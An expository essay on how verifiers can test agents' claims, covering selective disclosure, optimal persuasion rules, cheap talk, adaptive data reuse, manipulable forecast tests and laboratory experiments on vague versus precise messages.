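When noise is normally distributed, the best of a very large number of results reveals the quality almost exactly. Di Tillio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to exams that let candidates choose their questions. In France's *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, candidates draw a couple of subjects and speak on the one they prefer. Whether this choice gives examiners a better or worse measure of ability depends on how performance varies from question to question.

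The form of selection matters too. Di Tillio and colleagues find that, under normal noise, showing a result only because it lies above a fixed cutoff harms the verifier, even though showing the best of k results helps. A result just above the cutoff looks much the same whether the typical result is slightly or far below it.

I think the assumption that the verifier knows or can work out k matters more. The best of ten normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true quality, while the best of 100 is about 2.51 above it. A buyer who mistakes the best of 100 for the best of ten therefore overestimates the quality by almost one standard deviation. Readers are in this position when a researcher chooses which claim to make after seeing the data, or when a developer privately tests many variants of a model and publishes the highest score.

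If the agent may show all its results, the unravelling argument applies again and it ends up showing the whole file. Di Tillio and colleagues find that the verifier may nonetheless prefer to forbid this. Suppose results take little effort to produce but a lot to read, and the noise is normally distributed. If the verifier commits to reading only one result, the agent has a reason to keep running tests in search of a better one. The verifier doesn't see how many tests the agent ran but can infer the number from the agent's incentives and the effort each test takes, so it learns a lot from the one result it reads. The verifier must therefore know how hard testing is for the agent and what shape the noise has.

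### Deciding in advance which arguments to accept

A verifier can also let the agent choose what to show and change the criteria for success. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a speaker who always wants a request granted and a listener who can check only one fact. The listener commits in advance to a rule for which arguments it will check and accept.

A worker has held two previous jobs, and their performance score in each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A new employer wants to hire the worker if the two scores add up to at least 1, which is true of half of all workers. The new employer has time to call only one previous employer.

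If it ignores what the worker says, it can do no better than call the same previous employer every time and hire anyone who scored at least ½ there. This gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Suppose it instead lets the worker choose which job to discuss and hires anyone who can show a score of at least z. There are two ways to go wrong. A qualified worker may have both scores below z, and an unqualified worker may have one score above it. For z of at least ½, the probability of an error is

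½(2z − 1)² + (1 − z)².

If the employer lets the worker choose what to show but keeps the old pass mark of z = ½, the error is still a quarter, so the employer gains nothing. Raising the pass mark to z = ⅔ reduces the error to its minimum of one sixth. Compared with ignoring the worker, this lowers the false acceptance rate from 25% to 22% and the share of qualified workers rejected from 25% to 11%. The worker's freedom helps the employer here because the employer raised the pass mark to allow for it.

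Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no rule has an error probability below one sixth. They consider three workers at a time: a qualified worker, an unqualified worker with the same first score, and an unqualified worker with the same second score. Under any rule, the probabilities of error for these three workers add up to at least 1. If the employer rejects the qualified worker's best argument, that is an error. If the employer accepts it after checking at most one score, an unqualified worker with the same score could have made the same argument and been hired. Glazer and Rubinstein sort half of all possible pairs of scores into such threes, with no pair in more than one. Errors must therefore make up at least a third of that half, which is one sixth of the total.

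Sometimes the listener does better by choosing at random what to check. Suppose a buyer wants a pump with at least two of its three components sound, but can inspect only one. All eight combinations of sound and faulty components are equally likely. If the seller could choose which component to show, the buyer would accept all three types of pump that have exactly one sound component. It is better for the buyer to ask the seller to name two sound components, then toss a coin to decide which of them to inspect. Sellers with at least two sound components always pass, and sellers with one pass half the time. The probability of error is 3/16, compared with 1/4 under the best rule without a coin.

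The coin works because the seller has to claim more than the buyer can check, and doesn't know which half of the claim the buyer will look at. Restricting the seller to one claim about one component would remove this benefit. Anyone designing a form might want the agent to report more than the verifier has time to check, provided the verifier chooses what to inspect.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with two facts and a finite number of types, there is always an optimal rule that the listener would still be willing to follow after hearing the argument, given how the speaker behaves.

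### Messages that prove nothing

All of these rules rely on some hard evidence, even if only a single inspection. With pure cheap talk, permitting more messages may have no effect. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a conflict of interest limits how many messages can carry different meanings in equilibrium.

Suppose a pump's wear is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A manager wants to set a repair budget equal to the wear, while the engineer who reports on it wants a budget 0.1 higher. The engineer can't credibly report the exact figure, because the manager would expect exaggeration, but can credibly report whether the wear is above or below 0.3. The manager responds with a budget of 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". An engineer who sees wear of exactly 0.3 wants a budget of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so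 is indifferent between them. An engineer who sees less wear prefers the smaller budget, and one who sees more prefers the larger, so neither has a reason to lie.

A third message can't add information. For the engineer to be indifferent at each boundary, every range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the engineer's bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would have lengths d, d + 0.4 and d + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if d is zero. A form with ten grades of wear would therefore convey no more than a form with two, since the other eight would be unused or duplicate the meaning of those two.

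The cap rises as interests converge. With a bias of 0.01, up to seven messages can carry different meanings, but at 0.25 or more the engineer can convey nothing.

### What one more grade is worth to the sender

The engineer has difficulty because it decides what to say after seeing the wear. An agent that commits to a reporting policy beforehand can make use of more messages. For example, an inspection company might publish its method for turning test results into grades and risk its reputation if it departs from that method. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, ask how much such an agent gains from one more grade.

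If the sender's worst possible payoff is zero, adding a message to the k it already has raises its payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) of what it gets with k. To show this, we can start with the best policy with k + 1 messages and merge the two messages that contribute least to the sender's payoff. Those two contribute at most 2/(k + 1) of the total, and merging them leaves the other messages unchanged. So with k messages the sender can get at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of what it would get with k + 1, which rearranges into the bound.

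For seven messages the bound is one third, and Aybas and Turkel give an example that reaches it, in which the payoff rises from 0.75 with seven messages to 1 with eight. This could happen if a pump has one of eight equally likely faults, a workshop will start a repair only if it is certain which, and the inspector wants as many repairs as possible. With seven messages, the inspector can name six of the faults individually, but the seventh message has to cover the other two, so only six pumps in eight get repaired. With an eighth message the inspector can name every fault, and every pump gets repaired.

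Aybas and Turkel cite a 1998 survey of the fifty largest US banks, whose scales for grading loans had anywhere from two grades to the low twenties. Under the bound, adding one grade to a five-grade scale can raise the sender's payoff by at most 50%, while adding one to a twenty-grade scale can raise it by at most about 10.5%.

The bound concerns the sender's payoff, which can rise without any benefit to the verifier. Suppose the workshop will repair a pump once it is 90% sure of the fault, and at exactly 90% is indifferent between repairing it and doing nothing. With six or seven messages, the inspector's best policy is to send each message that names a fault for some pumps with other faults too, until the workshop's confidence in the named fault falls to exactly 90%. Going from six messages to seven raises the share of pumps repaired from about 69% to 83%. The workshop is no better off,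 because it is indifferent about every one of those repairs.

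## How does the number of claims an agent may make affect what a test can prove?

In most of the pump examples so far, inspecting a component always gave the right answer. A test on a sample can give the wrong one, so a false claim may pass by chance. If the agent sees the test data before choosing its claim, it can look for a false claim that passes, and it is more likely to find one when the rules permit more claims.

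### What each extra claim costs

Suppose a seller offers a rule for predicting which pumps will fail within a year, and claims it does better than a coin toss. The buyer has the records of n pumps, drawn at random from the factory's output, and accepts the claim if the rule gets at least 60% of them right.

Call a rule useless if it is right for at most half of all pumps. A useless rule passes only if its score on the records is at least 10 percentage points above its true accuracy. Let g stand for this gap, here 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent results strays from its expected value, gives

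e = exp(−2ng²)

as an upper bound on the probability that one particular useless rule passes.

Now let the seller look at the records and then choose among N rules. A useless rule can get through only if at least one of the useless rules scores 60%. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which statisticians call the *union bound*. The false acceptance rate is therefore at most N × e. If the buyer will tolerate a rate of at most d, it needs N exp(−2ng²) ≤ d, which rearranges into

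n ≥ ln(N/d) / (2g²).

For g = 0.1 and d = 0.05, this gives:

| What the seller may send | Possible claims (N) | Records needed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 1 | 150 |
| A form with eight yes/no fields | 256 | 428 |
| A 100-bit message | 2¹⁰⁰ | 3,616 |
| 100 words from a list of 1,024 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 34,808 |

The form might list eight warning signs, such as noise or a leaking seal, and ask the seller to tick the ones that predict failure. Each extra yes/no field doubles N, which adds about 35 to the number of records the buyer needs. That increase is small for a buyer with thousands of records but large for one with 150. With 150 records, a single useless rule has about a 0.9% chance of scoring at least 60% (Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser upper bound of 5%). If all 256 rules were useless and their scores were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be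 about 90%.

An honest seller must also be able to pass. By the same inequality, a rule that is right for 70% of pumps fails the 150-record test at most 5% of the time. Rules that are between 50% and 70% accurate may pass or fail, and narrowing that range takes many more records, because halving g quadruples n.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a more general version of the bound. If k bits can describe everything an analyst learned from the data before choosing a claim, the analyst could have chosen at most 2ᵏ different claims. The risk of error is at most 2ᵏ times the risk for a claim fixed in advance. Their proof assumes nothing about how the data arose or how cleverly the analyst searched. The bound also covers a perfect check, where e is zero and so is N times e. This is the appeal of proof systems that are sound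 against every message.

The buyer can divide its 5% tolerance unequally among the claims. It could reserve half for the most common claim on the eight-field form and share the rest equally among the other 255. The common claim would then need 185 records and each of the others 462. This would let the buyer permit unusual claims while placing most of the burden on the sellers who make them.

### When the cost disappears

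If the seller names its rule before the buyer draws fresh records, 150 records are enough, no matter how many rules the seller could have named. The seller may have searched through millions of rules on its own data, but the new records couldn't have influenced that search. Researchers rely on the same principle when they register a clinical trial's outcomes before the trial starts.

A test proves less if the seller fails, revises its rule and tries again on the same records. Dwork and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers often do this with a *holdout set*, the data they set aside for a final test. How much each retry weakens the test depends on what the buyer tells the seller.

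Suppose the seller gets ten attempts. If the buyer says only "fail" each time, the tenth rule can depend only on the fact that the first nine failed. That leaves one possible rule per attempt, so N is 10 and 265 records are enough. If the buyer gives the exact score each time, there are n + 1 possible scores per attempt and up to (n + 1)⁹ possible tenth rules. The bound then requires about 3,870 records.

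Yes/no answers can carry less than one bit each if the buyer can predict most of them. Suppose a seller asks 100 questions about the records before making its claim, and the buyer stops answering after the third "no". Without that limit, the answers could come in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but only 166,751 of those contain three noes or fewer, so the buyer needs about 750 records instead of 3,616. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in one of their two methods for reusing a holdout set. Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a claim's score on the analyst's own data with its score on the holdout set. If the two scores are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise it returns a score with random noise added.

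### Claims that overlap

The union bound overestimates the chance of error when claims resemble each other. Two rules that differ on one pump in a thousand nearly always pass or fail together, but the bound adds their chances of error as if the two errors never happened together.

Rules of the form "pumps louder than x decibels will fail" can use any number for x, so there are infinitely many of them and the bound gives no guarantee. On 150 records, though, they can produce at most 151 different sets of predictions, because changing x affects the predictions only when x passes a pump's noise level.

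Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which every possible combination of outcomes is matched by some rule in the class. The noise rules have a VC dimension of 1 because some threshold fits any single pump, whether it failed or survived, but no threshold fits a quiet pump that failed and a louder one that survived. When the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample protects the buyer against every rule in the class at once. Dwork and colleagues note that it then doesn't matter whether the agent chose its rule before or after seeing the data.

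Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, also use the VC dimension to describe a dispute between a theory's proponent, who presents the evidence, and a sceptical reader. The reader worries that no result of the proponent's experiment could have contradicted the theory. The VC dimension is the largest sample size for which this worry can be justified. Suppose a seller's theory is that pumps fail when their noise lies between two unspecified levels. Any results from two pumps of different loudness fit this theory, so testing them could not have contradicted it. With three pumps, the theory is wrong if the quietest and the loudest fail and the middle one survives.

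### An expert who may announce any probabilities

Suppose an expert says every morning how likely a pumping station is to break down that day. The expert has to speak before the outcome is known, so it cannot search the data for a claim that happens to fit. Even so, an expert that knows nothing can be almost certain of passing if the buyer insists on a test that would accept every correct theory.

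A buyer might first compare the average forecast with the share of days on which the station broke down. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how the expert can pass this test without knowing anything about the station. The expert keeps a running total of its forecasts minus the number of breakdowns. It forecasts 50% when the total is zero, 100% when the total is negative and 0% when it is positive. After the first day, the total is always either +½ or −½. So after 100 days, the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the breakdown rate, whatever happened at the station.

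*Calibration* is a stricter test. Among the days when the expert said 30%, the station should have broken down about 30% of the time, and so on for every other forecast. Let t be the number of days, n(p) the number of days with forecast p, and r(p) the share of those days with a breakdown. The calibration score is

C = Σ (n(p)/t) × (r(p) − p)²,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts the expert used. The expert passes if C is close to zero.

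An expert who follows a predictable rule can fail badly. If the station breaks down exactly when the forecast is below 50%, every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that an expert who may randomise can make the score arbitrarily small on any sequence of outcomes, given enough days.

Foster and Vohra (2011) explain this in a later survey, *Calibration*, with a game between the expert and an opponent who chooses the outcomes. Suppose the expert may forecast only whole percentages. If the opponent had to reveal its method first, including any probabilities it would use to choose at random, the expert could calculate each day's probability of a breakdown and round it to the nearest percent. Over a long enough period, the breakdown rates would match the forecasts closely. The minimax theorem, which covers games in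 which one player's gain is the other's loss, implies that neither player gains by seeing the other's strategy first if both may randomise. The expert therefore has some randomised method that does equally well without knowing how the opponent chooses the outcomes.

### What a calibrated forecast is worth

Calibration is easy to achieve partly because it doesn't reward detail. Suppose the station breaks down every second day. An expert who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, while one who says 90% on the days it breaks down and 10% on the others is not, even though the second expert is far more useful.

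The Brier score, the average squared error of a set of forecasts, is the sum of the calibration score and a *refinement score*, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Lower is better for all three scores.

| Forecasts | Calibration | Refinement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% and 90% in turn | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0% and 100% in turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

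Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, measure expertise by the refinement score. But a buyer can't simply set a pass mark for that score. If a station breaks down at random on half of all days, nobody can get a total score below 0.25. A test that accepts every truthful expert must therefore accept a total of 0.25, which an ignorant expert could get at any station by saying 50% every day.

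Foster and Hart show that calibration is equivalent to a guarantee for anyone who acts on the forecasts. A buyer who responds to each forecast as if it were true won't later find that some other response to that forecast would have worked noticeably better on average. The buyer can therefore take calibrated forecasts at face value, but calibration doesn't show that the expert knows anything about pumping stations.

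### Why a bluff can pass any finite test

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to every test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of days and accepts a truthful expert with high probability, whatever the truth is. An expert who knows nothing can pass any such test with the same probability by randomising their forecasts.

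In a station with twenty pumps, for example, the expert states the probability that each pump will be the first to break down. The buyer rejects the expert if the pump the expert called least likely breaks down first. The least likely of twenty pumps has at most a 5% chance of failing first, so the test accepts a truthful expert at least 95% of the time.

An ignorant expert can write twenty theories, one for each pump. Theory 1 gives pump 1 a 4% chance of failing first and each of the others just over 5%, theory 2 does the same with pump 2, and so on. Any one of these theories is risky, because the test rejects theory 7, for example, if pump 7 fails first. But if the expert picks a theory at random, its chance of rejection is exactly 5%, whichever pump fails first.

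The general argument again uses the game against an opponent. Suppose the opponent picks at random among several ways of producing outcomes and tells the expert the odds. The expert can combine those odds into a single probability theory and announce it. That theory is true, so the test accepts it at least 95% of the time. Because the test accepts truthful experts this reliably, the minimax theorem implies that the expert can do equally well by bluffing, without learning the odds.

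Adding checks doesn't help the buyer as long as the test keeps the two properties. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a method that stays calibrated on infinitely many subsets of days, such as even-numbered days or days after a breakdown. If the buyer picks one of several tests at random and the expert knows the odds, the mixture is another test of the same kind. An expert who can't guess the odds is worse off, since no single bluff works against all tests, as Olszewski and Sandroni prove.

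Penalties don't separate informed experts from bluffing ones either. Pomatto (2021) describes the problem as adverse selection, since experts know whether they are informed and buyers don't. Suppose the owner of the twenty-pump station pays £6 for a theory and charges £100 if the test rejects it. An informed expert expects to pay at most £5 in penalties, so she accepts the contract. A bluffing expert expects to pay exactly £5, whichever pump fails, so he accepts it too. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that penalties fail in this way for a wide class of tests, even if the bluffing expert judges the contract by its worst case.

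The buyer assumes less here than in the finite case. With the failure-prediction rules, the buyer knew that its records were independent draws from the factory's output, and it rejected any rule no better than a coin toss. Here it assumes nothing about how breakdowns arise and must be ready to accept any theory, including the theory that each day's outcome is a coin toss.

### Asking for the whole theory at the start

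An expert who gives a new forecast each morning reveals only a small part of its theory, because it never has to say what it would have forecast if the past week had gone differently. The buyer could instead ask at the start for a complete theory, with a forecast for every possible history of the station.

Olszewski and Sandroni call a test *future-independent* if it rejects a theory using only the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way. They show that an ignorant expert can pass any such test that is fair to truthful experts, even if the buyer collects data forever. Shmaya proved a related result for tests that use only the forecasts actually made. These tests remain open to bluffing even if the buyer waits to see an infinite record before deciding.

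A buyer who has the complete theory can also use its predictions about events that haven't happened yet, such as "if the station breaks down tomorrow, it will break down the day after". *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that is unlikely to reject a true theory and that no bluff is sure to pass. A longer, more detailed report therefore makes a stronger certificate possible, although the union bound might suggest the opposite.

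The drawback is that the test has no deadline. Looking a fixed number of days ahead isn't enough, because the theorem about future-independent tests also applies to tests that do this. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, one test of this kind can fail a bluffing expert in finite time but never finally passes anyone. The wait before it fails a bluff depends on the bluff and can be extremely long, so the test is of little use to a buyer who has to decide this year whether to hire the expert.

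### Bluffs that are too hard to compute

The minimax argument proves that a bluff exists, but the bluff may be too hard to compute in practice. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a test that exploits this. The test treats the outcomes as a string of zeros and ones, which may encode a large number followed by its prime factors. If the correct factors appear, the test checks the probability the expert assigned to them after the number was known, and rejects the expert if that probability was below, say, 5%.

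The test rejects a truthful expert less than 5% of the time, because it does so only when something happens that really had a probability below 5%. An ignorant expert may face a process that always produces the right factors, so to pass, it must give those factors a reasonable probability for any number that might come up. Its forecasts would then provide a fast way to factor large numbers, which most computer scientists think is unlikely to exist on ordinary computers. The test is quick to run because it is easy to multiply the factors and check that they are prime.

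Fortnow and Vohra seem to go too far in suggesting that Sandroni's theorem therefore has little relevance to practical forecasting. Their test catches a bluff only if the outcomes might contain the answer to a hard puzzle, such as the prime factors of a number, and a pumping station's breakdowns usually don't. A bluffer can pass the test that compares averages, which a real buyer might well use, by following a rule simple enough to apply with pencil and paper. The computational result is more encouraging for a verifier who can design the task as well as the test. *Can theories be tested?*, by Chung, Lui and Pass, takes a similar approach to forecast tests, with definitions of completeness and soundness modelled on interactive proofs.

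If the buyer knows that one of two experts is informed, a comparative test described in Foster and Vohra's survey can identify which one, to any desired precision, within a fixed time. If neither is informed, both may be able to pass a comparative test. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, argue that falsifiable predictions can separate experts from non-experts when the experts can gather more information and refine what they know.

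### Restricting the theories

A buyer can also announce that it will consider only certain theories, but whether this helps depends on which theories it excludes. Olszewski and Sandroni show that requiring every forecast to lie in a fixed range, such as 10% to 30%, doesn't prevent bluffing. If the opponent mixes processes whose probabilities all lie in that range, the mixture's probabilities do too. The expert can therefore announce the mixture, and the minimax argument still works.

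The argument fails if the buyer instead rules out middling forecasts, for example by requiring every forecast to be at most 30% or at least 70%. An equal mixture of a process that always has a 30% chance of a breakdown and one that always has a 70% chance gives a 50% chance on the first day, which the expert is not allowed to announce.

A simple test now works. The buyer counts a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%, and accepts the expert if at least 60% of the forecasts over 150 days were right. An informed expert is right at least 70% of the time, so by Hoeffding's inequality the expert fails the test with probability at most 5%.

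Suppose a fair coin decides each day whether the chance of a breakdown is 30% or 70%. An ignorant expert, who can't see the coin, is right half the time and passes at most 5% of the time. That figure is an average over all possible sequences of coin tosses, so for at least one sequence the expert's chance of passing is no higher than 5%. Each sequence corresponds to a permitted theory, so no bluff can be relied on to pass under all of them. The 150 here is the same number the buyer needed to test one fixed rule, because the benchmark is again a coin toss.

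This certificate rules out a bluff that works at every station, but an ignorant expert may still pass by luck at a particular one. For example, if the station breaks down on only 10% of days, an expert who says 30% every morning will almost certainly pass.

Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, propose a more natural restriction, which many standard statistical models satisfy. A theory is *learnable* if a forecaster can work out from the data which version of it applies. It is *predictive* if this learning eventually ends, so that new data hardly change the forecasts for the distant future. In their test, the expert must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies, which the buyer then checks. An expert who knows the process passes the test, and an uninformed expert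 cannot manipulate it.

Having to name a date makes bluffing difficult. Suppose the station breaks down on 10% of days until it changes its supplier of parts, and afterwards on either 20% or 80% of days, with equal probability. An informed expert knows when the change will come and can name a date a few months after it, when the new rate will be clear from the records. An ignorant expert has to guess. The change might come after whatever date it names, and a sharp prediction made before the change will be wrong about half the time. Choosing the date at random doesn't help, because the change might come after nearly all the dates that could be drawn.

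If the opponent had to reveal its own lottery over dates first, the expert could pick a date late enough to be almost safe. The order of moves now matters, so the minimax argument fails. The drawback for the buyer is having to wait until whatever date the expert names.

Restrictions can also make the expert unnecessary. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a buyer who knew that the process belonged to a simple family could learn almost everything from the data. For example, if every day had the same independent chance of a breakdown, the buyer could estimate that chance from the station's records.

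The more serious objection is that the truth may lie outside the permitted class. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that such a test rejects some potentially correct theories by definition. If the chance of a breakdown at a station is 50% every day, an honest expert can't say so, because forecasts in the middle of the range are excluded. If it picks a side anyway, it passes the 150-day test about 1% of the time, the same as someone guessing. If the true chance is 60% every day, the expert knows something useful but still can't report it accurately, and it passes only about half the time.

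## What do laboratory experiments show about vague, precise and free-form messages?

The models discussed so far mostly assume that a verifier can work out why an agent chose its message, and that an agent will send whatever message benefits it most. Economists test both assumptions in the laboratory by paying people to play the agent and the verifier. Some players trust messages too much and many dislike lying, so a restriction on messages can work better or worse than the theory predicts.

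### When every message must be true

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) compared vague and precise reports in a game with 158 players in Munich. Each sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5, with all six equally likely, and earned more the higher the receiver guessed. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess. Eighty people played under a flexible rule, which let the sender state any range that contained the true number, such as "2 to 5", or stay silent. The other 78 played under a precise rule, which let the sender either state the exact number or stay silent. Senders could not lie under either rule. Players kept the same role for 15 rounds, met a random partner each time and saw the true number afterwards.

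The game follows Hagenbach and Koessler's model of simple and rich languages, with *naive* readers who take messages at face value and *sophisticated* ones who allow for the sender's motives. If all readers were sophisticated, they would infer the true number through unravelling under either rule. A naive reader takes "2 to 5" to mean 3.5, and silence to mean 2.5. Senders who know this will state a range from the true number up to 5.

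If half the readers are naive, the model predicts these guesses from them:

| True number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any true range allowed | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Exact number or silence | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The naive reader's average error falls from 1.25 under the flexible rule to 0.67 under the precise one. The sophisticated reader makes no errors under the flexible rule. Under the precise rule, senders with 0 and senders with 1 all stay silent, so the sophisticated reader guesses 0.5 for both and has an average error of 0.17. Averaged over both kinds of reader, the error is about 0.63 under the flexible rule and 0.42 under the precise one.

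Deversi and colleagues prove that, in this game, the precise rule gives the lower average error whatever the share of naive readers. If almost all readers are naive, most of the average error comes from them, and the precise rule reduces their errors. If almost all readers are sophisticated, senders gain little by staying silent, so nearly all senders disclose the exact number and the sophisticated readers lose almost nothing.

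### Who gained from precision

The senders behaved much as the model predicts. Under the flexible rule, senders whose number was 3, 4 or 5 most often sent a range from their own number up to 5. Under the precise rule, senders with 0 or 1 almost always stayed silent, while 40% of those with 2 and more than 80% of those with 3 or above disclosed. Requiring precision reduced disclosure from 75% of rounds to 51.5%.

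Receivers distrusted silence, but not enough. Under the precise rule, silent senders' numbers averaged about 1.25, and receivers guessed about 1.65. Under the flexible rule, the true number lay on average 13% of the way up the range the message allowed, and receivers guessed 25% of the way up. Their guesses clustered at the bottom of the range and at its midpoint, as one would expect if some receivers were sophisticated and others naive.

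Deversi and colleagues classed receivers as naive if they guessed the midpoint in at least 15% of the rounds without an exact disclosure, and 43% met that standard. The naive receivers' average error was about 0.25 lower under the precise rule. Sophisticated receivers did slightly worse under it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The overall benefit is less certain. Across all receivers, precision reduced the average error by only 0.06, which is not significantly different from zero. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the raw data show no average effect. It attributes this to a few senders who had a 5 and stayed silent, which led receivers into very large errors. This happened in 12 of 1,185 rounds, 11 of them under the precise rule. Without those 12 rounds, the overall gain is significant at the 10% level.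 In the 828 rounds in which senders followed the predicted strategy, the gain is 0.16 and significant at the 5% level.

Deversi and colleagues' explanation is plausible, because senders with a 5 disclosed it 71% of the time in the first five rounds and about 93% afterwards. But the researchers chose which rounds to exclude after seeing the results, which makes the test less convincing. Real agents also sometimes leave good news off a form. The experiment is therefore better evidence that precision protects naive readers than that it improves accuracy on average.

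Practice helped receivers under both rules. Under the flexible rule, their guesses fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five. But they saw the true number after every round. A buyer who finds out only years later that a pump was worse than described would probably learn more slowly.

Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main consumer-testing organisation, already requires this kind of precision. It gives each product an exact mark and a category such as "very good", and sellers may not advertise the category without the mark. Deversi and colleagues argue that such a rule can be easier to enforce than compulsory disclosure, because a regulator can see that a claim is vague but may not be able to tell whether a silent firm is hiding a result or never had one. They also point out that an honest organisation may be vague because it is unsure of the figure,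 and that forcing it to give an exact number would make its readers too confident.

Even an exact disclosure can mislead if it is hard to read. Deversi and colleagues describe an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Complex Disclosure*, in which senders had to reveal their number but could present it as a string of numbers to be added up. Senders with low numbers used this complexity, and it fooled some receivers because they were overconfident in their ability to interpret the string. This is a different mistake from failing to ask why a sender chose a vague range. A form that asks for an exact figure may therefore also need to specify how the agent presents it.

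### When senders can lie

Daniel Wood's *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (2022) reports a different result from a game where senders could lie. Adding ranges to a menu of exact messages made senders more accurate on average, and receivers trusted them more. Wood attributes this to moderately honest senders using vague messages to avoid outright lies, which leaves fewer lies among the exact messages.

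In the Munich game, a vague message could replace only an exact truth or silence. If sellers can lie, a vague message can also replace an exact lie. Suppose a market has ten pumps of level 4 and ten of level 2. All ten sellers of level 4 pumps say "4". Of the ten sellers of level 2 pumps, five say "2", two lie and say "4", and three say "2 to 4" because they would rather not lie. The message "4" is then true in ten cases out of twelve, or 83%.

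Suppose the buyer bans ranges. If the three reluctant sellers say "4" instead, the figure drops to ten out of fifteen, or 67%. If they say "2", it stays at 83%, and the buyer also learns the exact level of three more pumps. Whether the ban helps therefore depends on what reluctant liars say instead of a range.

### Numbers or words

Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, asked the same senders for both kinds of message. They recruited 500 senders and 500 receivers online. Each sender saw a box of red and blue balls and had to tell a receiver how likely a red ball was. Depending on the round, the sender earned more if the receiver's estimate was accurate, high or low.

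Half the senders wrote a percentage and chose one of 13 words or phrases, such as "improbable" or "almost certain", to complete a sentence. They then said which of the two messages they would rather send. When they were paid for accuracy, they preferred words 14% of the time. That share rose to 35% when they wanted a high estimate and 40% when they wanted a low one.

The other half chose between an exact percentage and a range ten points wide. Being paid to persuade raised their preference for ranges by 30 percentage points, slightly more than the 25-point rise for words. This suggests that much of the appeal of words comes from their imprecision. If the true chance is 57%, "60%" is false, but "between 55% and 65%" is true and "probable" is defensible.

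To compare words with numbers, Thaler and colleagues asked participants what percentage they thought others would attach to each word. They then counted a message as slanted if it was more than three points from the truth in the direction that paid the sender. Among senders with a reason to persuade, 26% slanted their numbers and about half slanted their words. Looking at each pair of messages together, they found four patterns:

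| Number | Words | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Not slanted | Not slanted | 48% |
| Not slanted | Slanted | 28% |
| Slanted | Slanted | 22% |
| Slanted | Not slanted | 2% |

The 28% in the second row resemble the three reluctant sellers, and they gave honest numbers, which supports banning words. But these senders had little to lose by giving an honest number, since the experimenters sent the preferred format three-quarters of the time and most senders who wanted to slant their words could expect the words to reach the receiver. If numbers had been the only option, some of them might have lied. Thaler and colleagues suggest testing whether people choose differently when they supply only one message.

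Banning words would also have done little to reduce the largest distortions. Relative to the truth, numbers from senders who wanted a high estimate were over 20 points higher than numbers from senders who wanted a low one. The gap was only about two points wider for words and ranges combined. A minority of senders who told big lies accounted for most of the average slant in numbers, and they slanted their words as well.

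### What readers made of the words

Receivers' average errors, in percentage points, were much larger after words than after numbers:

| Sender's incentive | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Persuasion | 12.9 | 26.1 |

The first row shows that words lose information even when nobody wants to mislead. The second row overstates what a ban on words would achieve, because words and numbers tended to come from different senders. Based on the senders' stated preferences, people who preferred words sent nearly two-thirds of the persuasive messages in words and about a sixth of those in numbers. Senders who preferred words were also more likely to slant them.

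Thaler and colleagues told half the receivers what their sender was paid to do. Those receivers adjusted their estimates slightly after receiving a number, though the evidence for that is weak, and showed no sign of adjusting them after receiving words. They would have earned more by shifting their estimates against the sender's interest by about 6 points after a number and 16 after words.

So receivers gave too little weight to the sender's motive even when they knew it. They recognised that words were less informative than numbers, but couldn't tell from this which way to correct. Only 17% rated word messages "very informative", compared with 72% for numbers.

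A second study tested whether experts behave the same way. Thaler and colleagues asked 145 social scientists, most in tenure-track jobs, to describe the results of real policy trials to 66 government policymakers. The social scientists could give the effect in percentage points or choose a word such as "modest" or "substantial". Those paid for accuracy preferred words 13% of the time, and those paid to make the effect look large preferred them 41% of the time. The smaller the true effect, the more often the second group preferred words.

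Paying researchers to persuade raised the numbers they reported by 13% and the numerical equivalent of their words by 49%. The second increase came mostly from using more terms like "considerable" and "substantial", and rarely from calling an effect "enormous". Policymakers paired with these researchers estimated effects about 22% larger. The evidence that words persuaded them more than numbers did is only suggestive because it rests on 57 responses.

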